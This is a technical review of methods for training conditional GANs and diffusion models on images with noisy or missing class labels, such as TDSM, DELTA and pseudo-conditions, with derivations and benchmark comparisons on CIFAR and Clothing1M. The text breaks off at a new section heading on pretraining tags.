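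Kaneko and colleagues tested more varied conditions, comparing ordinary and robust versions of four GAN designs (DCGAN, WGAN-GP, CT-GAN and SN-GAN) at noise rates from 10% to 90%. They kept each design's default settings, because someone without clean labels could not tune them, and averaged two training runs per condition. The robust versions tended to beat the ordinary ones on all the class-wise measures, except for the WGAN-GP version of rAC-GAN under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. Overall FID was usually similar, but under symmetric noise the robust versions of CT-GAN and SN-GAN had the better FID in 32 of 40 comparisons.

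Many of the robust models failed on CIFAR-10 under 90% symmetric noise, which leaves 19% of the labels correct, even though they used the true T. The remedy adds a second classifier, Q, which learns to predict from a generated image the clean label the generator was given. The generator's loss includes −log Q(y | G(z, y)), which pushes the generator to make the classes distinguishable. This increases the mutual information between label and image, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Q trains only on generated images and the labels used to generate them, so it isn't trained on the dataset's wrong labels. But Q's loss would also be low if the generator consistently produced frogs for "ship", so the discriminator is still needed to match each label to the right class.

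These are the GAN-train scores on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, without and with the remedy:

| Base design | rcGAN | rcGAN with Q | rAC-GAN | rAC-GAN with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 25.3% | 31.9% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| WGAN-GP | 48.7% | 60.7% | 26.3% | 70.8% |
| CT-GAN | 30.6% | 36.7% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| SN-GAN | 20.5% | 47.3% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

The classifier-based rAC-GAN is ahead in every row once both have Q. On CIFAR-100 the remedy wasn't enough, and no rcGAN scored above 10.3%.

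### Real label errors in Clothing1M

Clothing1M, where only 61.54% of the labels are correct, is a harder test because its errors are real and may not fit any T. Kaneko and colleagues estimated T from 25,000 pictures that had both a trusted label and an original one. They shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and averaged three runs per condition. The GAN-train scores were:

| Training data | AC-GAN | rAC-GAN | cGAN | rcGAN |
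|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 clean pictures | 56.6% | – | 53.9% | – |
| 1 million noisy pictures | 49.5% | 51.7% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| Both | 52.8% | 57.0% | 51.7% | 55.0% |

On the noisy pictures alone, the corrections gained 2.2 and 1.2 percentage points, closing less than a third of the gap to the GANs trained on far fewer clean pictures. This is a much weaker result than on CIFAR-10 at comparable label accuracy.

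Errors in the estimate of T may contribute, but a more likely cause is that real labeling mistakes depend on the picture. Suppose sellers label 20% of all jackets "sweater", including 90% of knitted jackets, and never label a sweater "jacket". Only 10% of knitted jackets are then labeled "jacket". Under T, true jackets keep their label 80% of the time, so the 10% share implies that only one knitted jacket in eight is really a jacket. A generator that matches the noisy pairs would produce the other seven eighths when asked for sweaters. Other jackets keep their label more than 80% of the time, so the same calculation gives a share above 100%, and no generator can match the data exactly.

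A method that judges each picture separately might avoid this problem. *Soft Curriculum for Learning Conditional GANs with Noisy-Labeled and Uncurated Unlabeled Data* (2023) describes one in which a classifier replaces wrong labels and a confidence score determines how much each example counts in training the discriminator. Its success depends on whether the classifier can recognize a knitted jacket.

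The corrections helped more when Kaneko and colleagues combined the two sets of pictures, repeating the clean ones until they numbered 500,000. The gains rose to 4.2 and 3.3 points, and both robust models slightly outperformed the GANs trained on clean pictures alone. Without a correction, adding the million noisy pictures to the clean ones lowered the scores.

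## How do robust diffusion models recover the true classes?

Robust GANs corrupt the labels of generated images before comparing them with real ones. Diffusion models can't use this step because their training produces no finished images. Na and colleagues devised the first correction for diffusion training, called transition-aware weighted denoising score matching (TDSM). It blends the network's outputs for several classes and compares the blend with the usual training target. If the blending weights are right, each separate output becomes the score for a true class, even though the training labels are noisy.

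### The score for a noisy label

The noise added to the pixels doesn't depend on the label. The images under a noisy label are therefore still a mixture of true classes after degradation, in the same shares as before:

p(xₜ | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(xₜ | y).

Because ∇ log p equals ∇p / p, taking the gradient of both sides and dividing by p(xₜ | ỹ) gives

∇ log p(xₜ | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · ∇p(xₜ | y) / p(xₜ | ỹ).

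We can then replace ∇p(xₜ | y) with p(xₜ | y) · ∇ log p(xₜ | y), which leads to the main theorem:

∇ log p(xₜ | ỹ) = Σ_y w(y) · ∇ log p(xₜ | y), where w(y) = S(ỹ, y) · p(xₜ | y) / p(xₜ | ỹ).

The score for a noisy label is thus a weighted average of the scores for the true classes. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight w(y) is the probability that the image belongs to class y, given its recorded label and its degraded pixels. Wu and colleagues later proved the same formula for images with several candidate labels or none.

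Robust GANs need only one fixed table of label-error rates because the distribution of images with a given noisy label is a mixture of the true-class distributions with fixed weights. For scores, dividing by p(xₜ | ỹ) makes the weights depend on the image and the amount of noise added to it. Na and colleagues stress in their slides that a diffusion model needs information about each image even when label errors are random within a class.

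A one-dimensional example shows how much the weights vary. Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the two classes are bell curves centered at +1 and −1. Of the examples labeled "+1", 80% belong to the +1 class and 20% to the −1 class, and the proportions are reversed for "−1". If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 after the noise is added, the curves barely overlap, so a point at −1 labeled "+1" almost certainly belongs to the −1 class. The weight on its recorded class is about 0.001. With a standard deviation of 3, the point's position is only weak evidence of its class, and the weight is 0.76, close to the 0.8 in S.

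### Why fixed weights give the wrong optimum

TDSM replaces the network's single output in the ordinary loss with a weighted sum of its outputs s for all the classes:

loss = ‖Σ_y w(y) · s(xₜ, y, t) − (αₜx − xₜ)/σₜ²‖².

Training on this target pulls the weighted sum toward the noisy-label score. Each degraded image gives one equation for each label it could carry, so c classes give c equations for c unknown outputs. By the theorem, the true-class scores solve all of them. They are the only solution if S has an inverse, because the table of weights is S with its rows and columns multiplied by positive numbers, which keeps it invertible. The multipliers are positive because Gaussian noise gives every class some probability of producing any degraded image.

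Na and colleagues also considered a simpler loss that uses S(ỹ, y) in place of w(y), in the spirit of the GAN methods. Its optimum is S⁻¹ times the noisy-label scores. In the example with two bell curves, that makes the output for the +1 class

1.33 · (score for label "+1") − 0.33 · (score for label "−1").

At the point −1, this compares with the correct score as follows:

| Standard deviation | Posterior weight on +1 | Correct score for +1 | Optimum with fixed weights |
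|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 8.0 | 0.014 |

Under heavy noise, the fixed weights are nearly right. When little noise remains, the correct score pushes the point strongly toward +1, but the fixed-weight network leaves it where it is. Near −1, the scores for both noisy labels point to the center of the −1 class, and so does any combination whose weights add up to 1. A sample that has drifted into the wrong class by then stays there.

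### How the training works

Nobody can observe the posterior weights directly, so Na and colleagues first train a classifier h. It takes a degraded image and its noise level and predicts the noisy label. If h(i) is its probability for label i, and nᵢ is the number of training images with that label, then

w(y) = [S(ỹ, y) · n_ỹ / h(ỹ)] · Σᵢ S⁻¹(y, i) · h(i) / nᵢ.

The sum corrects the classifier's predictions for label errors, leaving the evidence for class y from the picture alone. The factor in front then brings in the evidence from the recorded label.

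This formula is sensitive to small errors in h. For the point at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect classifier would give the label "+1" a probability of 0.2002. If h gave 0.19 instead, the weight would be −0.07, which is impossible for a probability. Na and colleagues prevent this by passing the classifier's output through the transition matrix, as in forward correction. In the example, this keeps h(+1) between 0.2 and 0.8.

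Once the classifier is ready, each training step of the diffusion model runs like this:

1. Draw an image with its recorded label, pick a noise level and degrade the image.
2. Calculate the posterior weight of every class.
3. Run the diffusion network for the recorded class and for every other class with a weight above 0.01.
4. Multiply the outputs by their weights, add them up and compare the sum with the target.
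5. Update the network through its output for the recorded class only, treating the other outputs as constants.

Without the 0.01 threshold, the network would have to run once for every class at every step. On the CIFAR datasets, only 1.3 classes exceed the threshold on average. At 40% symmetric noise, training on 1,000 images took 2.43 seconds instead of 1.77 on CIFAR-10, and 3.06 instead of 1.78 on CIFAR-100. Generating images takes no longer than before.

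The restriction in step 5 saves memory, and it leaves the ideal solution unchanged because the output for each label must still satisfy the same equation. But in practice it wastes data, because it makes TDSM mostly ignore mislabeled pictures at low noise levels. For example, if a picture of a frog is labeled "ship" and there is little noise, the posterior weight on "ship" is close to zero, so the picture hardly affects the network's output for ships, as intended. The full loss would also use the picture to improve the output for frogs, but step 5 treats that output as a constant.

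*Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) explicitly reduces the influence of pictures that appear mislabelled. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from random noise to an image. The method gives a training picture less weight if the network's output for some other class fits it better than the output for its recorded class. This comparison needs no transition matrix.

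Posterior weights can also correct a model while it generates images. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model that uses no labels generates the image, and a classifier's gradient steers it toward the requested class. If the classifier learned from noisy labels, the inverse of the weight table converts its gradients into those for the true classes. Na and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and, without retraining the diffusion model, got images that matched their classes better at the same overall quality.

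### Results when the error rates are known

In the main experiments, the training program used the true error rates. Each cell below shows the result of ordinary training, followed by the result of TDSM.

| Dataset and noise | FID | Class-wise FID | Classification accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 2.00 → 2.06 | 16.21 → 12.16 | 66.8% → 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 2.07 → 2.43 | 30.45 → 15.92 | 47.2% → 62.3% |
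| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 2.17 → 2.55 | 48.94 → 23.36 | 29.7% → 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 2.22 → 2.44 | 72.51 → 53.57 | 9.9% → 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 2.23 → 2.06 | 15.18 → 12.54 | 69.0% → 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 3.36 → 6.85 | 100.04 → 93.24 | 15.4% → 21.2% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 2.73 → 2.81 | 89.13 → 73.13 | 23.5% → 34.5% |

TDSM improves both class measures in every row. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reaches about the same class-wise FID as ordinary training with 20% noise. Clean labels would give a class-wise FID of 10.23. TDSM also lowered class-wise FID from 29.31 to 15.87 with a second diffusion design. Na and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments at 40% noise three times and found most of the differences statistically significant.

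They also trained one of Kaneko and colleagues' robust GANs on the same data. Its images were much less realistic, with an FID of 11.08, but its class-wise FID of 27.03 was better than the uncorrected diffusion model's 30.45. Under heavy label noise, correcting for the noise can improve class accuracy more than using a better generator.

The method is weakest on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, where class-wise FID closes only a fifth of the gap to the clean result and ordinary FID doubles. Cong, Bao and Hoang-Thanh (2025), in *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score-based Discriminator Correction*, suspect that skipping classes causes this, and simple arithmetic supports them. When 40% noise is spread over 99 wrong classes, each gets about 0.004. If an image is so degraded that the posterior weights are close to S, every wrong class falls below the threshold of 0.01 and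 is skipped, although together they hold 40% of the total weight. The published algorithm doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so the network must produce overly large outputs to reach the target. Asymmetric noise puts the whole 40% on a single other class, which stays above the threshold, and FID barely changes.

On Clothing1M, Na and colleagues estimated T in the same way as Kaneko and colleagues. TDSM lowered FID from 6.67 to 4.94 and raised the classification accuracy score from 46.5% to 47.8%. This gain is about as small as the one the robust GANs achieved on the noisy pictures alone, and when Cong and colleagues retrained both models, TDSM had the worse FID. Na and colleagues saw little difference between the generated pictures, which they attribute to the assumption of class-conditional noise.

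"Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models" also applied TDSM to the original benchmark labels, assuming 5% symmetric noise. Most measures improved slightly, which the paper took as a sign that the benchmarks contain errors. Some do, since the handwritten digits with the lowest posterior weights on their recorded labels included mislabeled and ambiguous ones. But the improvements are weak evidence of errors. On CIFAR-10, class-wise FID improved only from 10.23 to 10.18, and the classification accuracy score fell from 77.7% to 77.1%.

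### Why the wrong weights worked almost as well

Na and colleagues also trained a model with the fixed weights from S. Although these weights give the wrong optimum, the model nearly matched TDSM on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment that trained the noisy-label classifier for only 100 passes through the data instead of the usual 4,000.

| Training | FID | Class-wise FID | Classification accuracy score |
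|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.2% |
| Fixed weights | 3.20 | 16.26 | 63.5% |
| TDSM | 2.43 | 15.92 | 62.3% |
| TDSM, classifier stopped early | 2.55 | 14.06 | 65.6% |

One reason for the near tie is probably that an image's class is settled before the fixed weights become badly inaccurate. Cong and colleagues used a pretrained classifier to predict, at each sampling step, the class of the image a diffusion model was heading toward. The predicted class changed most often in the middle of sampling and hardly ever toward the end. In the example with two bell curves, the fixed weights are almost right under heavy noise and fail only when little noise is left, when the model is mostly adding detail to an object whose class is already set.

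The fixed-weight optimum also resembles classifier-free guidance. It takes the score for the requested label and subtracts a little of the score for every other label, which pushes samples away from images that are common under those labels. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the share of images from the wrong class would drop from 40% to about 8% if the classes didn't overlap and sampling followed the scores ideally. Real sampling only approximates this, but the calculation suggests that even the "wrong" weights remove most of the errors.

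This account also fits the higher FID. Subtracting the other labels' scores produces fewer images near the border between two classes, so the output should be easier to classify but less complete. The fixed-weight model did score higher than TDSM on density (118.9 against 111.6), which measures how closely generated images cluster where real images are common. Na and colleagues likewise suspect that this model skips regions where label noise has a large effect. When they pushed TDSM's samples away from the noisy-label score, every measure except FID improved. The sample pictures in their paper use this extra push, so they probably look more accurate than plain TDSM output would.

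The last row of the table suggests another cause, an overtrained classifier. With longer training, the classifier got better at predicting the noisy labels but worse at revealing the true classes of nearly undamaged images. It had started to memorize the errors, much as Toner and Storkey found for forward correction. Early stopping gave TDSM a clear lead over fixed weights on both class measures. So overtraining explains the near tie in the original comparison at least as much as any weakness in the theory does. But a developer without clean labels would have trouble choosing when to stop, because both class measures require clean labels.

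### Cleaning the labels first

If a classifier can estimate the true class of each picture, one could simply replace the suspicious labels and then train as usual. Na and colleagues tested this with VolMinNet, a method that trains a classifier and estimates the transition matrix together, using only noisy labels. They then compared ordinary training and TDSM on the cleaned labels, reducing the noise rate in TDSM's matrix to allow for the errors that were left. These are the class-wise FIDs at 40% noise:

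| Dataset and noise | No correction | TDSM only | Cleaning only | Cleaning and TDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 30.45 | 15.92 | 11.42 | 10.88 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 15.18 | 12.54 | 10.62 | 10.61 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 100.04 | 93.24 | 72.17 | 71.18 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 89.13 | 73.13 | 75.05 | 73.06 |

Cleaning alone beats TDSM alone in three of the four rows, and in all four on the classification accuracy score. This may be partly because TDSM wastes mislabeled pictures. Once a cleaner has relabeled a picture of a frog from "ship" to "frog", the picture trains the right class at every noise level.

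Adding TDSM after cleaning still helped, but usually not by much. A second cleaner, DISC, gave a similar result on CIFAR-100. With symmetric noise, DISC alone lowered class-wise FID to 67.52, close to the 66.97 from clean labels, and adding TDSM lowered it only to 67.33. With asymmetric noise, DISC alone gave 78.93, and adding TDSM lowered this to 76.62. That is still worse than the 73.13 from TDSM without cleaning, perhaps because a cleaner that confuses two similar classes makes some labels worse.

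## What if the error rates are unknown or the classes are many?

Most of the good results so far come from training with the true transition matrix T, which developers with real datasets don't know. Researchers could estimate T for Clothing1M from pictures with trusted labels, but few datasets have that many trusted labels. Otherwise, developers have to estimate T from the noisy labels alone or train without it.

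### How noisy labels can reveal their own error rates

Noisy labels alone don't determine T. In the earlier dataset of ships and frogs, 20% of each carry the other's label. The true T fits these data perfectly, but so does a T with no errors, if we treat "ship" as the name of a class that is 80% ships and 20% frogs.

To rule out the second reading, most methods assume that every class has anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to it. If a picture is certainly a ship, the probabilities of its possible noisy labels are exactly the "ship" row of T. Patrini and colleagues use this to estimate T. They first train an ordinary classifier on the noisy labels. For each label, they then find the picture to which the classifier gives that label the highest probability, and copy the classifier's output for that picture into the label's row of T. Finally, they train a new classifier with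 this estimate.

VolMinNet, the label cleaner that Na and colleagues used, learns T and the classifier h together. Wu and colleagues give its objective as

average loss(Tᵀh(x), ỹ) + λ · log det T.

The first part is forward correction. The second part favors a T with a small determinant, so its rows are similar and the assumed errors are large. In the example, the chance of the label "ship" ranges from 20% for pictures that are certainly frogs to 80% for pictures that are certainly ships. A T without errors has a determinant of 1 and fits this range. The true T also fits, with a determinant of 0.8 · 0.8 − 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.6. A T with 30% errors has a determinant of 0.4, but it doesn't fit because no picture could then have an 80% chance of being labeled "ship". The true T therefore has the smallest determinant of any T that fits the data.

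With two classes, VolMinNet needs anchor points too, but with more it needs only a wide enough spread of pictures between the classes. With only ships and frogs, if even the clearest pictures were just 90% certain, the label "ship" would never be more than 74% likely, and both methods would estimate an error rate of 26% instead of 20%.

Thekumparampil and colleagues learn T while they train the GAN. Their RCGAN-U corrupts the generator's labels with an estimated matrix, and training adjusts both the matrix and the generator until the generated pairs match the real ones. This alone could produce a matrix with no label errors and a generator that draws frogs for 20% of "ship" requests. The classifier h, which they added to prevent swapped classes, probably prevents this as well. It has learned to predict noisy labels, so it gives "ship" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of a ship and 0.2 for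 a picture of a frog. With a logarithmic loss, the extra term averages 0.22 if the generator draws only ships for "ship" and 0.50 if a fifth of them are frogs. The lower loss favors pure classes, and the matrix then has to account for the errors. On digits and CIFAR-10, RCGAN-U came close to the performance of the RCGAN that used the true T.

All these methods also need T to have a dominant diagonal, which roughly means that the correct label is the most likely one for every class. Otherwise nothing in the data shows which class is which. A dataset in which 70% of cats are labeled "dog" and 70% of dogs are labeled "cat" looks exactly like one with 30% errors in which the two words have swapped meanings.

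Experiments by Kaneko and colleagues fit this. On CIFAR-10, their robust GANs did almost as well with the two-stage estimate of T as with the true T, except under asymmetric noise of 70% and 90%. At those rates, the picture most likely to be labeled "cat" is a dog, so the estimate swaps the two classes.

### Why more classes make estimation harder

The table shows label fidelity under symmetric noise in the same experiments. Each cell gives the result for the uncorrected GAN, then the result for the robust version with the estimated T.

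| Noise rate | AC-GAN → rAC-GAN, CIFAR-10 | cGAN → rcGAN, CIFAR-10 | AC-GAN → rAC-GAN, CIFAR-100 | cGAN → rcGAN, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.7% → 95.3% | 81.1% → 85.3% | 72.4% → 76.6% | 54.3% → 53.4% |
| 30% | 91.7% → 93.2% | 60.2% → 79.0% | 65.0% → 67.1% | 33.9% → 36.6% |
| 50% | 88.9% → 92.0% | 38.5% → 84.8% | 63.1% → 68.1% | 13.9% → 37.7% |
| 70% | 86.7% → 87.7% | 23.2% → 82.8% | 48.0% → 1.0% | 5.9% → 1.0% |
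| 90% | 40.9% → 70.4% | 13.1% → 15.9% | 9.1% → 2.5% | 1.9% → 1.7% |

At up to 50% noise, correcting with the estimated T helped in nearly every case, even with 100 classes. At 70% noise on CIFAR-100, both robust GANs generated the requested class only 1.0% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. The uncorrected AC-GAN still did so 48.0% of the time, so a bad estimate of T can be much worse than no correction.

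Kaneko and colleagues blame heavy label mixing and the small number of images per class. A matrix for ten classes has 90 independent entries, and one for 100 classes has 9,900, but both datasets contain 50,000 training images. At 70% noise, each wrong label goes to about 0.7% of a CIFAR-100 class, or three or four of its 500 images. Even someone who knew every true class could measure such rates only roughly. Assuming symmetric noise would reduce the 9,900 entries to a single number, but real labeling errors rarely follow such a simple pattern.

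Diffusion models have trouble with many classes too. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (*Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, 2025) found that TDSM often collapsed on CIFAR-100 under heavy symmetric noise, and they left out its results at 60% and 80% noise. (This is not the group that studied slight label corruption.) Skipped classes may again be the reason. At 80% noise, every wrong class falls below TDSM's threshold when the image is badly degraded, so the program skips them all and drops 80% of the total weight.

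### Using the generator to infer the true labels

DELTA, the method by Wu and colleagues, doesn't start from a known T. It treats the true class y of each picture as a hidden variable and tries to make the observed pictures and labels as probable as possible:

log p(x, ỹ) = log Σ_y p(x, y, ỹ).

This is hard to maximize directly, so DELTA maximizes a lower bound. Leaving out parts that don't affect training, the bound is

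log p(x | ỹ) + Σ_y q(y) · log p(y | x, ỹ),

where q(y) is the current estimate of the probability that the picture belongs to class y. The first term rewards the model for making pictures likely given their recorded labels. The second rewards it for agreeing with the current estimate of the true class. Training alternates between updating this estimate and updating the model, as in the classic expectation–maximization algorithm.

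To update the estimate, DELTA uses the diffusion model as a classifier. The program adds noise to a picture, has the network remove it once for each possible class, and measures how far each result is from the original. If the network restores a picture better as a frog than as a ship, the picture is probably a frog. The program weights the errors by noise level, adds them up, and converts them into probabilities:

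p(y | x) ∝ exp(−weighted error for class y).

During training the picture is already degraded, so the program first estimates the original without using a label. To make the probabilities more stable, it computes them with a moving average of recent versions of the network.

This is slow because every picture needs a network run for each class at many noise levels. Very low noise levels are uninformative, since the network can restore the picture whatever the label, and very high ones are unreliable. DELTA therefore samples only intermediate levels. In a test on CIFAR-10, this cut classification time from 18.43 minutes to 0.67, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%.

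DELTA combines two losses to update the model. The first is TDSM's loss, with the estimated class probabilities as posterior weights. The second trains the network to classify better, using a target that starts from the recorded label but shifts toward the class to which the moving average gives the highest probability.

An example with three classes shows the effect of the shift. Suppose both the network and its moving average give a picture of a frog an 80% probability of being a frog and 10% for each other class. In ordinary training, the label "frog" pushes the network's frog score up with a strength of 0.20, and a wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.80. If 60% of frogs have the right label, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones, and the network drifts toward predicting the noisy labels. DELTA's target changes the strengths to 0.53 up and 0.47 down. The upward pushes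 then outweigh the downward ones, so the network becomes more certain that the picture is a frog.

DELTA's theory is less complete than TDSM's. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight for class y is proportional to T(y, ỹ) · p(y | xₜ), so it depends on an entry of T. Wu and colleagues say that DELTA doesn't need an advance estimate of T, but they don't explain what replaces this entry in the first loss. If the program left it out, the weights would be the same for every recorded label, and each degraded picture would give only one equation for all the class scores. The proof that DELTA recovers the true scores also assumes that the estimated probabilities have become correct. Nothing guarantees this, although in the experiments DELTA's classification accuracy rose and then leveled off, while the comparison model's rose and then fell.

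### Missing and uncertain labels

The same approach works when a picture has a list of possible labels or no label at all. For a missing label, DELTA uses its own estimate of the class as the target. For a list, it sets the probability of every class not on the list to zero and rescales the rest. Both cases fit a transition matrix if we add a column for "no label" and one for each possible list.

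Wu and colleagues compared DELTA with a version that keeps the classification loss but trains the images directly on the recorded annotations, without posterior weights. These are the class-wise FIDs on CIFAR-10, where clean labels gave 9.83:

| Annotation | Without posterior weights | DELTA |
|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric noise | 29.84 | 13.85 |
| 40% asymmetric noise | 14.70 | 13.24 |
| Lists with random wrong candidates | 27.18 | 10.65 |
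| Lists with class-dependent wrong candidates | 32.44 | 11.56 |
| Labels for only 10% of pictures | 11.84 | 11.77 |
| Labels for only 1% of pictures | 16.25 | 16.12 |

DELTA helps most with the candidate lists. In the random version, the true class was always on the list and each wrong class had a 50% chance of being on it, so the average list contained 5.5 of the ten classes. DELTA still came within a point of the result with clean labels. With missing labels, class-wise FID hardly changed, even though the built-in classifier's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 76.4% when only 1% of the pictures had labels.

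DELTA also helped when a dataset had several kinds of label problem at once. In one test, 20% of the pictures had correct labels, 20% had wrong ones, 30% had candidate lists and 30% had no label. Class-wise FID fell from 30.17 to 16.24. On a medical dataset with seven types of skin lesion and 20% symmetric noise, it fell from 91.38 to 65.44.

### Replacing the labels during training

Chen and colleagues also avoid estimating T. They replace each recorded label with a pseudo-condition, a list of numbers that starts as all zeros and changes during training. A small addition to the diffusion network predicts the recorded label from the degraded picture. The program mixes this prediction into the picture's pseudo-condition, and the diffusion network trains on the result.

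Neural networks learn simple patterns before they memorize exceptions, so the predictor should at first recognize a frog labeled "ship" as a frog. On CIFAR-10, the program freezes the pseudo-conditions after 25,000 steps, before the predictor has had time to memorize the errors. The diffusion network then continues training on the frozen pseudo-conditions.

Under 40% symmetric noise, even a perfect predictor would give a ship only a 0.6 probability of being labeled "ship", and about 0.044 for each other class. But these probabilities are the same for every ship, whatever its recorded label, so using them removes the mixing of classes.

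On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, using pseudo-conditions alone worsened class-wise FID to 37.09, from 30.45 with ordinary training. The full method also adds random noise to the pseudo-conditions until they are frozen. The noisier the picture, the less noise it adds to the condition, so a nearly intact picture comes with a nearly random condition, and a picture that is pure noise comes with its exact pseudo-condition. With this change, class-wise FID dropped to 10.64, close to the 10.23 from clean labels.

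Chen and colleagues see the added noise as a form of data augmentation that strengthens early learning. The noise may also stop the predictor from copying the current pseudo-condition. The predictor receives this condition along with the picture, so it could repeat an old mistake without using the picture. When the picture is clear and the condition is random, the predictor has to use the picture.

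The method did not help on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, where its class-wise FID was 89.34, against 89.13 for ordinary training and 73.13 for TDSM with the true T. This noise gives 40% of each class the labels of similar classes, so the pseudo-conditions of similar classes may be too alike. The method also used different mixing rates for symmetric and asymmetric noise, and an empirically chosen stopping point, both of which are hard to set without clean labels.

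### Correcting a finished model

Cong and colleagues leave the trained diffusion model unchanged and correct only how it generates images. They use existing techniques for detecting wrong labels to train a discriminator to judge whether an image matches its label. During generation, the discriminator's gradient steers the image toward the requested class.

In the ideal case, this recovers the correct score. Let D be the probability that a degraded picture with label y comes from correctly labeled data and not from the faulty distribution that the model has learned. If both sources are equally common, a perfect discriminator satisfies

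D / (1 − D) = p_clean(xₜ, y) / p_faulty(xₜ, y).

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the difference between the two scores, so

clean score = faulty score + ∇ log [D / (1 − D)].

Cong and colleagues got better results when they applied the correction only early in generation, which fits their finding that an image's class rarely changes toward the end. The method requires little computation and works on existing models, but the discriminator can be only as good as the technique used to find the wrong labels.

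### Why the published results disagree

Wu and colleagues ran all these methods themselves on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The table compares their class-wise FIDs with the figures published by Na and colleagues for ordinary training and TDSM, and by Chen and colleagues for pseudo-conditions.

| Method | Symmetric, original | Symmetric, Wu and colleagues | Asymmetric, original | Asymmetric, Wu and colleagues |
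|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.45 | 29.84* | 15.18 | 14.70* |
| TDSM | 15.92 | 16.42 | 12.54 | 14.96 |
| Discriminator correction | – | 21.30 | – | 15.70 |
| Pseudo-conditions | 10.64 | 17.92 | 12.47 | 13.92 |
| DELTA | – | 13.85 | – | 13.24 |

*With DELTA's classification loss but no posterior weights.

For symmetric noise, the sources report nearly the same figure for TDSM, but their figures for pseudo-conditions differ by more than seven points. DELTA ranks first with Wu and colleagues' figures, but pseudo-conditions rank first with their inventors' figure.

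The amount of training may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps with 64 images each, or 12.8 million images in total. Chen and colleagues followed EDM, a standard recipe for diffusion models that uses about 200 million images in batches of 512. At that batch size, their network trains on 12.8 million images before they freeze the pseudo-conditions. If Wu and colleagues froze theirs after the same number of steps, their predictor had trained on only an eighth as many images by then.

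The two groups may also have measured their results differently. Chen and colleagues report a coverage of 93.8% for their model at 40% symmetric noise, meaning that 93.8% of real images have a generated image close by, but only 81.9% for a model trained on clean labels. At 20% asymmetric noise, their class-wise FID is 6.8, far better than the 10.23 from clean labels. Wrong labels are unlikely to help that much. The clean-label row and the baselines at 20% and 40% noise exactly match the figures from Na and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them and took new measurements only for their own method. Generating more images per class, for example, would raise coverage and lower class-wise FID. The 10.64 is therefore weak evidence that pseudo-conditions almost match clean labels.

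The advantage of pseudo-conditions under extreme noise is also uncertain. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues report a class-wise FID of 33.53 for pseudo-conditions and 41.56 for TDSM. With 80% noise, the figures are 68.39 and 78.98. But Na and colleagues had reported 23.36 and 53.57 for TDSM with the true T at the same noise levels, both better than the results for pseudo-conditions. Chen and colleagues attribute TDSM's failures to errors in estimating T. If their TDSM runs used an estimated T, their results show an advantage only when T is unknown.

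A simpler method may beat DELTA even then. When Na and colleagues cleaned the labels with VolMinNet and trained an ordinary diffusion model on them, class-wise FID was 11.42 with 40% symmetric noise and 10.62 with 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 13.85 and 13.24 for DELTA. The training setups differ, but they gave similar results with clean labels (10.23 and 9.83). The two approaches can also be combined, since training DELTA on labels that another method had already cleaned gave better classification accuracy than the cleaning method alone.

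### Conditions that don't fit in a table

Wu and colleagues name two limits of DELTA. It needs a fixed, finite list of classes, so it can't handle new classes that appear later, and its theory assumes class-conditional noise.

The first limit is partly computational, since estimating a picture's label takes a separate network run for every class. All of DELTA's class-wise image results come from datasets with ten classes or fewer. For CIFAR10-N and the 100-class CIFAR100-N, both labeled by human annotators, Wu and colleagues report only overall measures such as FID. Those measures ignore labels, so they can't show whether DELTA corrects human labeling mistakes.

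Pseudo-conditions don't need a list of classes, because a pseudo-condition can be any list of numbers. Chen and colleagues used this to train a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The condition is a camera image, and they distorted a share of the images in the training data. The score is the overlap between the block and the target at the end, averaged over three training runs:

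| Distorted images | Ordinary training | With the full method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| 60% | 68.4 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 68.5 | 71.8 |

Only the gain at 20% is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The results also don't show that the method could repair wrong labels from an unlimited set, because a distorted camera image still shows roughly where the block is, while a wrong label points to a different class.

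As for the second limit, the flow-matching method that Kurucu and colleagues published in 2026 evaluates each picture separately and doesn't use T. It still compares a fixed set of classes, and it can detect a wrong label only if the network has learned what the right class looks like. If sellers label most knitted jackets "sweater", the network will probably learn that knitted jackets are sweaters. DELTA's estimates and the pseudo-conditions would probably repeat the mistake, because they also depend on classes learned from the labels.

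## How are pretraining tags assigned, and do their errors fit the matrix model?

The image methods fail on knitted jackets because the labeling errors depend on the content of the picture. Most pretraining tags come from a program that scores each text, so their errors probably depend on content too, and the damage they do depends on which texts the program gets wrong.

### Tags for toxic sentences

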